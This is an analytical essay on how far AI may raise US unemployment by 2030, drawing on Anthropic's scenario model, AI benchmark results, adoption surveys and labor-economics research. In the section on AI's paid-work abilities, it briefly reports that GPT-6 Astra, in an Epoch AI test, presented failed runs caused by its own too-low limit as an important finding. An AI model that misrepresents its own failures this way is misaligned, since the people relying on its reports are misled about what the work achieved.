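Eighteen economists commented on a draft, including Acemoglu and his frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo. Their comments led to changes, such as letting pay in the two groups diverge, but Anthropic lists several criticisms that remain unresolved. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Reviewers also said the model gives only a coarse picture of how job loss harms workers, because it doesn't follow individuals.

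Some reviewers also questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. In the model they almost have to, because automation removes tasks and reinstatement returns only some of them. Raising σ from 0.5 to 2 to represent stronger demand would make augmentation create work, but knowledge employment in the substantial scenario would still have to fall by about 3.3 percent, rather than 4.5. Someone who expects AI to increase the number of programmers or accountants disagrees with the structure of the model, and no plausible σ fully captures that view.

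More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, AI increases the resources available for research, but this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. New ideas also don't make AI better. The scenarios account for AI improving AI only indirectly, through higher values for the inputs.

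Benjamin Moll, another of the reviewers, doubts the extreme scenario for the opposite reason. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call annual growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a better baseline, which is close to the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent. Moll has also bet $40,000 that US GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent in any single year by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth, so Moll presumably puts the chance below 20 percent and the other side puts it above. In the extreme scenario, Moll would lose the bet about four years before the deadline.

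Anthropic, which published the paper, also sells AI, and Jones became a paid Anthropic employee on June 30, 2026, according to a disclosure in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the "weak links" essay (Jones 2026). Even in the worst scenario, GDP is a third higher, which makes the product look very valuable. But the paper gives every equation and input, and Tabarrok used its code to rerun the model over ten years. Readers who distrust Anthropic's numbers can replace them, though it is harder to add what the model leaves out.

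### The inputs that separate the three views

The next table shows which inputs matter most for displacement. It uses the exact version of the hand calculation, starts with the extreme scenario, and changes one input at a time to its modest value.

| Inputs | Required fall in knowledge employment since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Extreme scenario | 23% |
| Gain of 0.30 instead of 0.80 | 23% |
| Automated share of 50% instead of 90% | 15% |
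| Reinstatement of 50% instead of none | 10% |
| Reach of 20% instead of 50% | 8% |
| Adoption of 20% instead of 60% | 6% |
| Modest scenario | 1% |

Slow adoption alone reduces the displacement by almost three quarters. In the model, AI with extreme reach but modest adoption does 10 percent of the economy's work, slightly less than in the substantial scenario. This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI could become extremely capable without eliminating many jobs by 2030. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Michigan Public that he expects fast technical progress but slower adoption than most people assume.

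The size of the gain barely affects displacement but greatly affects growth. Doubts about an economic boom are therefore a weak reason to dismiss the possibility of mass job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of "so-so" automation implies the same.

McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, has said that AI use so far looks more like skilled workers getting more done than like wholesale automation (赵, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*). If that continued, the automated share would stay well below 90 percent, though it is already about three quarters where businesses connect Claude to their own software.

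Goldman's view is consistent with a lot of displacement, provided it is gradual and people can move to other work. Unemployment exceeds 10 percent only if AI does a large share of knowledge work within about three years, mostly in place of people and with few new tasks to replace the old ones. Displaced workers must also find it unusually hard to switch occupations, and their pay must fall too slowly to save their jobs.

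The unemployment rate can't yet show which scenario is closest to reality, because nearly all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. The curves for *m* and *d* imply that AI does 1.6 percent of the economy's work at the end of 2026 in the modest scenario and 2.6 percent in the extreme one. A year later, the figures are about 2 and 7 percent. Korinek says in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing.

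## How fast employers are handing knowledge work to AI

In Korinek and colleagues' model, no input affects job losses more than adoption, the share of suitable work that people do with AI. Adoption is easily confused with AI's test results and the share of firms that use AI, which appear more often in the news. AI has matched or beaten professionals on about 85 percent of the tasks in one well-known test, and about 21 percent of US firms use AI, but people probably use it for only a few percent of the country's work.

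### What AI can do on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval test consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each task calls for finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks a winner or calls a tie.

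When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, the best model scored 47.6 percent, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent for that later model, counting wins and ties. TechRadar describes the earlier score as wins alone, so ties may account for part of the increase.

Newer models are probably better still, but OpenAI listed no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step jobs in business software, compared with 18.1 percent for OpenAI's previous model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Employers also have several strong models to choose from. In November, the top three models in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which ranks models against each other on the GDPval tasks, came from three different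 companies and had scores too close to tell apart.

Scores are much lower on the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in October 2025. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and include architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large jobs pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

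| Best AI system at the time | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent on Scale Labs' leaderboard, just behind Opus 5.5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) attributes the 41.3 percent figure to Anthropic's own comparisons.

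Better models explain only part of this increase. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 on a project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and work for up to 24 hours, while a second AI agent criticized its drafts as a demanding client would. Employers can use the same methods, so the improvement is still real for them.

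One likely reason for the gap between the two tests is that much of the Remote Labor Index consists of 3D models, animation and audio, which most offices rarely need. An insurance company could therefore probably get more out of AI than a score of 41 percent suggests. But both tests give the model clear, self-contained assignments. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even very high scores would therefore not mean that AI could take over whole occupations. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work done directly with clients, which is a large part of many office jobs.

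In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards that apply to employees. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented those failures as an important finding. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest available, and none met the standard.

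### How many firms and workers use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a representative sample of US businesses about AI every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure is 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at 17 to 20 percent from December to early May. The share was just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's summary of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

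The Census Bureau's figures on firms' AI use from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones, because the survey question changed. The bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that uses AI only to write job ads would count under the new question but probably not under the old one, so any jump in late 2025 comes partly from the new wording.

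Growth seems to have slowed, though the new question makes this hard to judge. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that the share of firms using AI rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025 under the old question. The increase from 18 to 21 percent in about half a year is equivalent to an annual rise of roughly 36 percent.

Firms have also become better at predicting their own AI use. In 2023, they expected use to grow almost twice as much over six months as it did. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. In the first months of 2026, the expected share was 20 to 23 percent, which doesn't suggest a sudden jump in the second half of the year.

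A larger share of workers than of firms report using AI. In November 2025, about 41 percent of people in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work, according to Allen. If firms that use AI employ 32 percent of workers, at least 9 percent of workers must be using it at firms that report no AI use. This figure is rough because the two surveys cover somewhat different people, but it suggests that many employees use chatbots without any plan by their employer. Companies can't easily cut staff because of time savings they don't know about.

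Adoption looks faster still when measured by how many people have ever started using AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put generative AI use at about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But that figure includes personal uses, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, that have little to do with unemployment.

### How much of the work AI does

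None of these figures measures how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user whether AI drafts one newsletter or handles every insurance claim.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. According to Todd's review of AI forecasts, AI already assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. The figures come from different kinds of data, and a task can count as assisted when AI does only a small part of it. Even so, the current level of AI use is very uncertain. If 5.7 percent is the better measure, AI use has already passed the 4 percent that the modest scenario assumes for 2030, yet unemployment has fallen. That would suggest most current use helps workers rather than replacing them.

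The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has the best-known data on this question. It puts the automated share of use at about half in chat and three quarters where businesses connect Claude to their own software. The business figure matters more for jobs because a company, rather than an individual employee, sets up the connection, which can then run thousands of times without anyone operating it.

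But this is one company's data, and Claude is especially popular with programmers, who can hand over whole tasks more easily than most people. The split also counts uses of Claude, not hours of work or pay, so a two-line email can count as much as a week's analysis. And automated use doesn't always replace someone's work. A company might have Claude summarize every customer call, which nobody did before because it would have cost too much. The three-quarters figure therefore probably overstates how often AI replaces workers across the economy. It may still be a reasonable guide to where things are heading if more companies build AI into their software.

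### Why productivity figures settle little

Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It would probably have risen faster if AI already did a large share of the country's work at a much lower cost. Fast automation could still have begun, because its effect on productivity would be too small to see at this stage.

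The formula in Anthropic's model gives a total productivity gain so far of about 0.25 percent if AI is used for 1.4 percent of work with a saving of 0.30. If AI is used for 5.7 percent of work, which is Todd's figure, the gain is about 1 percent, spread over several years. Productivity growth often changes by that much from one year to the next for other reasons.

The difference in AI use between the modest and extreme scenarios amounts to only about 0.2 percent of output at the end of 2026. A year later it amounts to around 1 percent and might start to become noticeable.

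A better productivity figure wouldn't prove much either. If companies stop hiring because they are worried about the economy but their sales hold up, output per hour rises even if AI contributes nothing. And "so-so" automation can eliminate jobs while adding almost nothing to productivity.

Official statistics may also miss some of the gains. *AI Dark Output*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, uses the example of a basic will. If AI cuts its price from $150 to $0.50 within a year, spending on wills almost disappears, and the statistics can record a fall in output even though people have as many wills as before. This could become a serious problem if prices collapse across many services, but AI is used for too little work today for the statistics to be missing a boom.

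### The case for slow adoption

OpenAI acknowledges that major technologies have usually taken more than a decade to go from invention to wide use. Part of the delay comes from reorganization, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize. The cost of checking AI's work also slows adoption, because it can make using AI uneconomic even when the AI often succeeds.

Take the average project in the Remote Labor Index, for which a freelancer charges $633. Suppose a client lets AI try first, at a cost of $150, and hires the freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. The client comes out ahead if checking costs less than

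success rate × $633 − $150.

| AI's success rate | Average saving on freelancers | Left over to pay for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $100 | −$50 |
| 25% | $158 | $8 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $261 | $111 |
| 70% | $443 | $293 |

The client loses money at Fable 5's success rate even if checking is free. With Fable 5.2's higher success rate, the client can pay for about five hours of checking at the freelancers' average rate before losing money. These numbers are rough because $150 was Fable 5's spending limit, not its average cost, and because AI may succeed more often on cheap projects than on expensive ones.

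AI can't yet be trusted to check AI-produced work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated reviewer for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to agree with human reviewers about older models. It then approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25 percent. A company that relied on this kind of automated checking would send its clients a lot of bad work. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude, and a reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice.

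AI is getting cheaper, which leaves clients more money to spend on checking its work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a lower price for the new models than for the previous versions.

### The case for a sudden change

The same arithmetic could also make adoption sudden. A company gains nothing from using AI on a kind of task until the success rate passes the break-even point, and after that it has a reason to use AI every time. This has already happened with simple charts at Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from their test, and Epoch partly automates it in its daily work. A model that meets 65 percent of the criteria for some other task may be of limited use today, but a version or two later it may be able to take over the task.

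Adoption can rise without a jump in AI's abilities. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) supports Neil Thompson's "rising tide" account of gradual improvement. It found few abrupt jumps in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. Total adoption will also rise steadily if tasks pass their break-even points at different times. It would be sudden only if many tasks passed them at about the same time.

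In October 2026, Imas, Koh and Legg gave a reason to take that possibility seriously when they argued that coordination among AI agents has thresholds. Much office work consists of people passing things to each other, so agents that work well alone may be of little use until they can work together reliably.

For example, suppose an insurance claim goes through 20 steps, each handled by a different agent, and a single mistake spoils the result.

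| Chance that an agent gets its step right | Claims with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

Raising each agent's accuracy from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the share of correct claims, though the improvement looks small in a test of one agent. The insurer might have needed a person between every two agents before the improvement and only a few people afterward. Many jobs could then disappear quickly, including those of people who mainly coordinate others.

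GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grade single pieces of work, so it is hard to tell how close such a threshold might be. Mistakes also do less damage in real processes than in the example. If a clerk checks each claim halfway through, many mistakes never reach the customer, and better agents improve results more gradually. The insurer would still have to reorganize its work around the agents, which takes time.

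Gradual adoption looks more likely for 2027, mainly because firms have recently predicted their own AI use well and don't expect a jump. This is weaker evidence about 2028 and beyond, because those predictions cover only six months.

### What adoption would look like by the end of 2028

The table estimates AI use at the end of 2028 on the path to each of the three outcomes. The values in the first two rows come from S-shaped curves drawn between Korinek and colleagues' values for mid-2026 and their scenarios for 2030. The last row assumes that the share of firms using AI rises in proportion to the second row, starting from 21 percent.

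| At the end of 2028 | Unemployment barely rises | It rises modestly | It passes 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| Share of suitable work done with AI | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Share of firms using AI | 35% | 60% | 87% |

If the share of firms keeps rising by about 6 percentage points a year, it will reach roughly 37 percent by the end of 2028, close to the figure in the first column. If it instead keeps growing by 36 percent a year, it will reach about 47 percent, between the figures in the first and second columns. Neither projection is close to the figure in the third column.

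High adoption alone wouldn't produce mass unemployment. The third column also assumes AI replaces workers in nearly all of its uses. If half of that use still helped people do their jobs, doing 15 percent of work with AI would be much less alarming.

The share of firms using AI is the easiest of these numbers to follow, but it could be falsely reassuring. An insurer that uses AI only for marketing already counts as a user, so the Census Bureau's headline figure wouldn't change if the insurer handed all its claims to AI next year. The share of work done with AI would rise, but the two current estimates of that share differ by a factor of four. Until better data exist, a rise in automated use through companies' own software would be a more useful warning sign than a rise in the number of firms that use AI.

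## Whether new tasks and growing demand replace automated work

People may still have plenty of work even if companies hand much of their current work to AI. Most economists have long rejected the idea that there is only a fixed amount of work to go around, which the British economist David Schloss named the "theory of the Lump of Labour" in 1891. But the amount of work for people doesn't have to grow as fast as the economy. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that demand for labor keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of national income stays constant. In the United States, that share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s.

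### Displacement, reinstatement and productivity

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the demand for labor by total pay and explain its growth mainly by three effects. Displacement takes tasks away from workers, reinstatement gives them new ones, and the productivity effect is the extra demand for labor that cheaper production creates. Roughly,

growth in total pay ≈ productivity effect + reinstatement − displacement.

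When an insurer's software takes over routine claims, the work its clerks lose is displacement. If the insurer then cuts its prices, sells more policies and needs more sales agents, that is the productivity effect. A new job auditing the software's decisions is reinstatement. The full calculation also adjusts for shifts between industries and for changes in the cost of labor relative to capital.

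Nobody records how many tasks each industry automates or creates, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the numbers from the share of each industry's income that goes to workers. They first remove the part of any change in that share that wages and the cost of capital can explain. They then count any remaining fall over a five-year period as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement.

| Average effect on labor demand per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
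|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net | −0.01% | −0.35% |

New tasks almost exactly matched automated ones in the four decades after World War II, but made up for only half of them in the next three decades. Displacement sped up most in manufacturing, and productivity growth also slowed.

The ratio of new tasks to automated work, which Korinek and colleagues assume is one half in their modest scenario, is less certain than the net loss. The method treats each industry as either automating or creating tasks in a given period. If banks automated 3 percent of their work and added 2 percent, the method would record 1 percent of displacement and no new tasks. If it missed 0.35 percentage points a year of both displacement and new tasks after 1987, the true ratio would be two thirds, with the same net loss. The method can also count higher profit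 margins as automation, since both reduce the workers' share of income.

Weak reinstatement did not bring high unemployment. The unemployment rate averaged 6.2 percent in 1987 and 4.4 percent in 2017. The net loss of 0.35 percent a year was small enough that the productivity effect outweighed it, and the loss hurt workers mainly by slowing pay growth.

### New kinds of work since 1940

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used job titles to identify new work. The Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 titles to classify the jobs people write on their forms, and it adds a title once enough people report it. It added "Sommelier" in 2010 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. By comparing successive editions, the researchers estimated that about 60 percent of people employed in 2018 worked in kinds of jobs that had entered the index since 1940.

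That figure is probably too high. The index doesn't show how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, 5 percent of its workers held them. For the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used what individual workers had written on their forms and found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have put the share at about one in three.

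In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers had jobs introduced since 1930. That is about 3.6 percent of workers per decade, though the researchers warn that new work doesn't appear at a steady rate. At that pace, jobs with new titles would employ about 3 million people after five years, or 50,000 more each month. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 125,000 workers a month. This comparison somewhat understates new work, because people also take on new tasks in jobs that keep their old titles.

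Some technologies lead to much more new work than others. For *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. A method for strengthening fingernails, for example, augments the work of nail technicians, while a mail-processing machine automates the work of mail handlers. Augmentation led to new job titles and more employment. Automation reduced employment and created no new titles. If AI follows this pattern, a high share of automation would remove more existing work and bring less new work to replace it.

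New work often goes to different people from those who lost their old work. Workers under 30 and people with more education are the most likely to have new work, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. Since 1980, much of the new work for people without a college education has been in low-paid personal and health services. A 58-year-old claims clerk is therefore unlikely to get a new job auditing AI, but a recent graduate has a better chance, which could offset some of the harm from slower hiring. Workers in new jobs earn 1.8 percent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, and 3.8 percent more if the job is linked to new technology.

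### When lower prices create more work

Demand for labor can also recover without any new tasks, if lower prices lead customers to buy more of what people already make. Suppose each worker's output rises by a factor *g* and the price falls in step, to 1/*g* of its old level. Customers then buy *g*^ε times as much, where ε is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Each unit takes only 1/*g* as much work, so the amount of work changes by a factor of

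*g*^ε / *g* = *g*^(ε − 1).

The table applies this to accountants whom AI helps to prepare 1.5 times or three times as many tax returns.

| Demand elasticity (ε) | Purchases, *g* = 1.5 | Jobs, *g* = 1.5 | Jobs, *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% | −42% |
| 1 | +50% | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% | +73% |

Better AI creates jobs for accountants when ε is above 1 and reduces them when ε is below 1. Fast progress is therefore not in itself bad for employment, as Bessen (2018) also argues in *AI and Jobs*.

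The table's assumption that the price falls in step with productivity is optimistic. If accountants' pay makes up 60 percent of the price and other costs per return stay the same, a 50 percent rise in output per accountant cuts the price by only 20 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, jobs would fall by 7 percent instead of rising by 22 percent. Keeping every accountant would require an elasticity of about 1.8. Firms with little competition may cut their prices by less than 20 percent.

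The cotton industry shows how rising productivity can first create jobs and later destroy them. During the 19th century, output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold, but people bought 100 times as much cloth, so making it took roughly three times as much labor. In 1958, mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers. By 2011 they employed 16,000, partly because of imports but mostly because productivity kept rising while demand no longer did. Bessen estimates that demand for steel and cars became less responsive to price in much the same way as demand for cloth.

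| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people have many uses for a product and value some much more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, but curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. Suppose the values of different uses for cloth are spread evenly from $0 to $10 a yard. At a price of *p* dollars, the elasticity of demand is *p* / (10 − *p*), which is 4 at $8 a yard, 1 at $5 and 0.25 at $2. As the price falls, employment rises until the price reaches $5 and then declines, because by then people have most of the cloth they want.

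Some office work already seems close to that last stage. The number of insurance claims depends mostly on how many things go wrong, so cheaper processing would hardly raise it. Legal advice may be more like cloth in 1810, since many people who could use a lawyer can't afford one. Bessen notes that employment of paralegals grew as software for searching legal documents spread. Demand for software may also be elastic. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates of the equivalent number for tasks across the whole economy, which range from below 1 to above 1. These estimates leave it unclear whether AI that makes workers more productive will raise or lower the number of jobs in the occupations it affects.

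If AI does an entire job, extra demand for the product creates no work for people in that job, however elastic demand is. Technology has rarely taken over an entire job. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected the pattern to continue for another 10 or 20 years, partly because AI in 2018 failed "miserably" at many things that people could do. In December 2026, AI fails that badly at far fewer office tasks.

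### What happens to the rest of the job

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, so the effect of automation depends partly on which tasks it leaves to workers. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson use inflation-adjusted hourly pay to compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations in which computers took over a lot of routine work.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
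|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problems that fewer people can solve. For inventory clerks, they took over the harder part, such as working out prices, and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. More people could then do the inventory job, and its pay fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Apart from this effect, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the decline in the number of accounting clerks could have another cause, since businesses may have had all the bookkeeping they needed.

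AI could make a claims clerk's job more skilled or less skilled. If it handles the simple claims and leaves the disputes, insurers will need fewer but more skilled clerks, and some current clerks won't qualify. If it decides the disputes and leaves clerks to phone customers and collect photographs, the pay will probably fall, but people who have lost other office jobs could do the work. The second outcome would be better for the unemployment rate but worse for many clerks. It may also be more common than in the past, because AI can do expert tasks, such as legal analysis, that earlier office software could not.

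The tasks left to people also limit how much AI can raise a worker's output. If AI does half of a job instantly, the worker can at most double their output. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 and prices that fall in step with productivity gains, the occupation would then lose 29 percent of its jobs, instead of the half it would lose if demand stayed fixed. If AI does 90 percent, output per worker can rise tenfold and the occupation loses 68 percent. Amodei's hopeful remark that everyone would then do the remaining 10 percent holds only if customers want ten times as much. That seems unlikely within a few years for most kinds of office work.

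All of this assumes that the remaining tasks stay with the same worker. An insurer might instead give them to a supervisor and eliminate the clerk's job. Autor and Thompson think tasks stay together because splitting them up makes communication harder. They give the example of professionals filing their own travel expenses because only the traveler knows the reason for each one. An AI agent that can read the traveler's calendar and email could probably work out most of the reasons, so AI may make some of these tasks easier to separate.

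### Jobs that AI has created so far

LinkedIn's analysis of job postings found that AI created 640,000 US jobs between 2023 and 2025, according to a press report that Human Progress quotes. These jobs equal about 0.4 percent of US employment and include white-collar positions such as AI engineer and head of AI, but not temporary construction work. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Destroy Jobs* (2026) reports more than a million new US roles, but that total includes building data centers. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) reports 1.3 million new AI roles and over 600,000 data center jobs worldwide.

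A new AI role doesn't always add a job, because a company may create it to replace another role, such as a data analyst with an AI engineer. LinkedIn's count of new AI roles therefore can't simply be subtracted from the number of jobs lost. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI slowed US job growth by about 16,000 a month, after accounting for both jobs added and jobs lost.

Counts of job ads that mention AI are an even weaker measure of job creation. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that US postings requiring AI skills rose by 66 percent in 2025, to 2.8 percent of all postings. An accounting firm that adds AI skills to its usual ads raises this count without creating a job.

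A large data center needs thousands of workers during construction but often only dozens to a few hundred once it is running, according to Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026). In some cases the permanent staff is less than a tenth of the construction workforce.

Data center construction already matters to the national job market. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, finds that essentially all net job growth in construction and manufacturing in 2026 came from four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related infrastructure. Those industries also do work unrelated to AI, so the finding isn't a count of AI jobs, but it does show that construction employment is vulnerable to a cutback in data center building.

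Some evidence suggests that data centers bring lasting local benefits. *What Jobs Do Data Centers Actually Create?* (Bolt, 2026) cites research by Bahar and Wright for the Brookings Institution, which found that data-processing employment rose by 56 percent in the decade after a county got its first large data center. But that increase is from a small base, so it adds few jobs. A county with 500 data-processing workers would gain 280.

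Factories that the US government commissioned during World War II are a more encouraging precedent. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties with these plants than in similar counties, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* That effect is real but modest next to the average share of 7.2 percent. However, the data centers built for AI need far fewer workers to run than factories do.

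The Economist argued in September 2026 that AI's "initial effects" on employment "look positive", according to Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026). That may be right, and temporary jobs lower unemployment as much as permanent ones while they last. But companies have to build data centers before AI can do much of the country's work, so the construction jobs come first and could start to disappear just as displacement picks up. Most of these jobs also suit electricians and plumbers better than former claims clerks.

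### Whether new tasks will come in time and go to people

New kinds of work have usually grown slowly. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the Census Bureau's index only in 2000, although people had worked in the field for decades. Displacement can be much faster. When AT&T introduced mechanical telephone switching between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators in affected cities fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade, according to research that Autor and colleagues cite.

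The past rate of new-task creation is reassuring only if AI spreads slowly. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, AI automates about 0.4 percent of the economy's work a year until 2030 in the modest case, 2.3 percent in the substantial case and 7 percent in the extreme case. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks appeared at a pace of 0.47 percent a year from 1947 to 1987. At that pace, new tasks would replace all the work AI automates in the modest case, about a fifth of it in the substantial case and less than a tenth in the extreme case. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures aren't measured in quite the same way, and some new tasks would have to make up for other kinds of automation.

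AI might also speed up the creation of new tasks. A company can create a new role in a week, and LinkedIn's 640,000 jobs appeared within about three years. Demand can respond even faster, because a law firm that cuts its prices can serve more clients without any new occupation. The elasticity of demand for existing services therefore probably matters more for unemployment by 2030 than new kinds of work do.

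But people may not get the new tasks. A power loom could weave cloth but couldn't keep the mill's accounts, so the office jobs that came with larger mills went to people. A general-purpose AI model can attempt a new office task as soon as someone describes it. Some of the jobs AI has created consist of training it to do more tasks, and workers who do these jobs well may help AI take over those tasks sooner.

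The historical record can't show how often new tasks went straight to machines. *New Frontiers* counts only new work that people did, and Autor and colleagues say they have no way to measure the rest. In theory, machines could keep taking over tasks until almost no income went to workers. That is unlikely by 2030, because many new tasks will involve physical work, personal contact or decisions for which someone has to be legally responsible. New tasks done entirely on a computer, for which displaced office workers would be best qualified, offer much less protection.

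## When lost jobs turn into lasting unemployment

Even if the economy creates enough new jobs for everyone who loses one to AI, those workers still have to find openings and get hired. The unemployment rate depends heavily on how long that takes. Searches take longer when office workers can't easily move into other kinds of work, and longer still if the layoffs come during a recession or help cause one.

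### Moving out of office work

Most people who lose a knowledge work job and find work again return to knowledge work. Using US household survey data from 2010 to 2019, Korinek and colleagues found that 19 percent of unemployed knowledge workers who found work took a job outside knowledge work. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers and 10 percent for managers and professionals.

That difference would matter a lot if office hiring fell sharply. An unemployed knowledge worker normally has about a 22 percent chance of finding a job in a given month. The table splits that chance according to the shares above and reduces only the part that comes from knowledge jobs. It assumes all three groups start at 22 percent.

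| Previous job | Average search, normal times | Knowledge hiring halves | Knowledge hiring stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and office | 4.5 months | 7 months | 16 months |
| All knowledge work | 4.5 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| Managers and professionals | 4.5 months | 8 months | 45 months |

The groups fare about equally badly as long as companies still do some office hiring, but if hiring nearly stopped, managers and professionals would search for work much longer than the others. Unemployment could reach 20 percent, the top of Amodei's range, only if many experienced people lost their jobs, and experienced people move into other work least often.

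But the low rate of switching is partly a choice. A manager who gets another management job within two months doesn't learn whether a builder or a care home would have hired them. If managers had no such jobs to go to, more than 10 percent of those who found work would find it in other fields. But they would all be applying at once, which is partly why Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario lowers knowledge workers' search strength outside their field from the usual 17 percent of their strength within it to 8 percent. The 8 percent is plausible because they estimate about 9 percent for managers and professionals even in ordinary times. There is no similar estimate to support the 4 percent in the extreme scenario.

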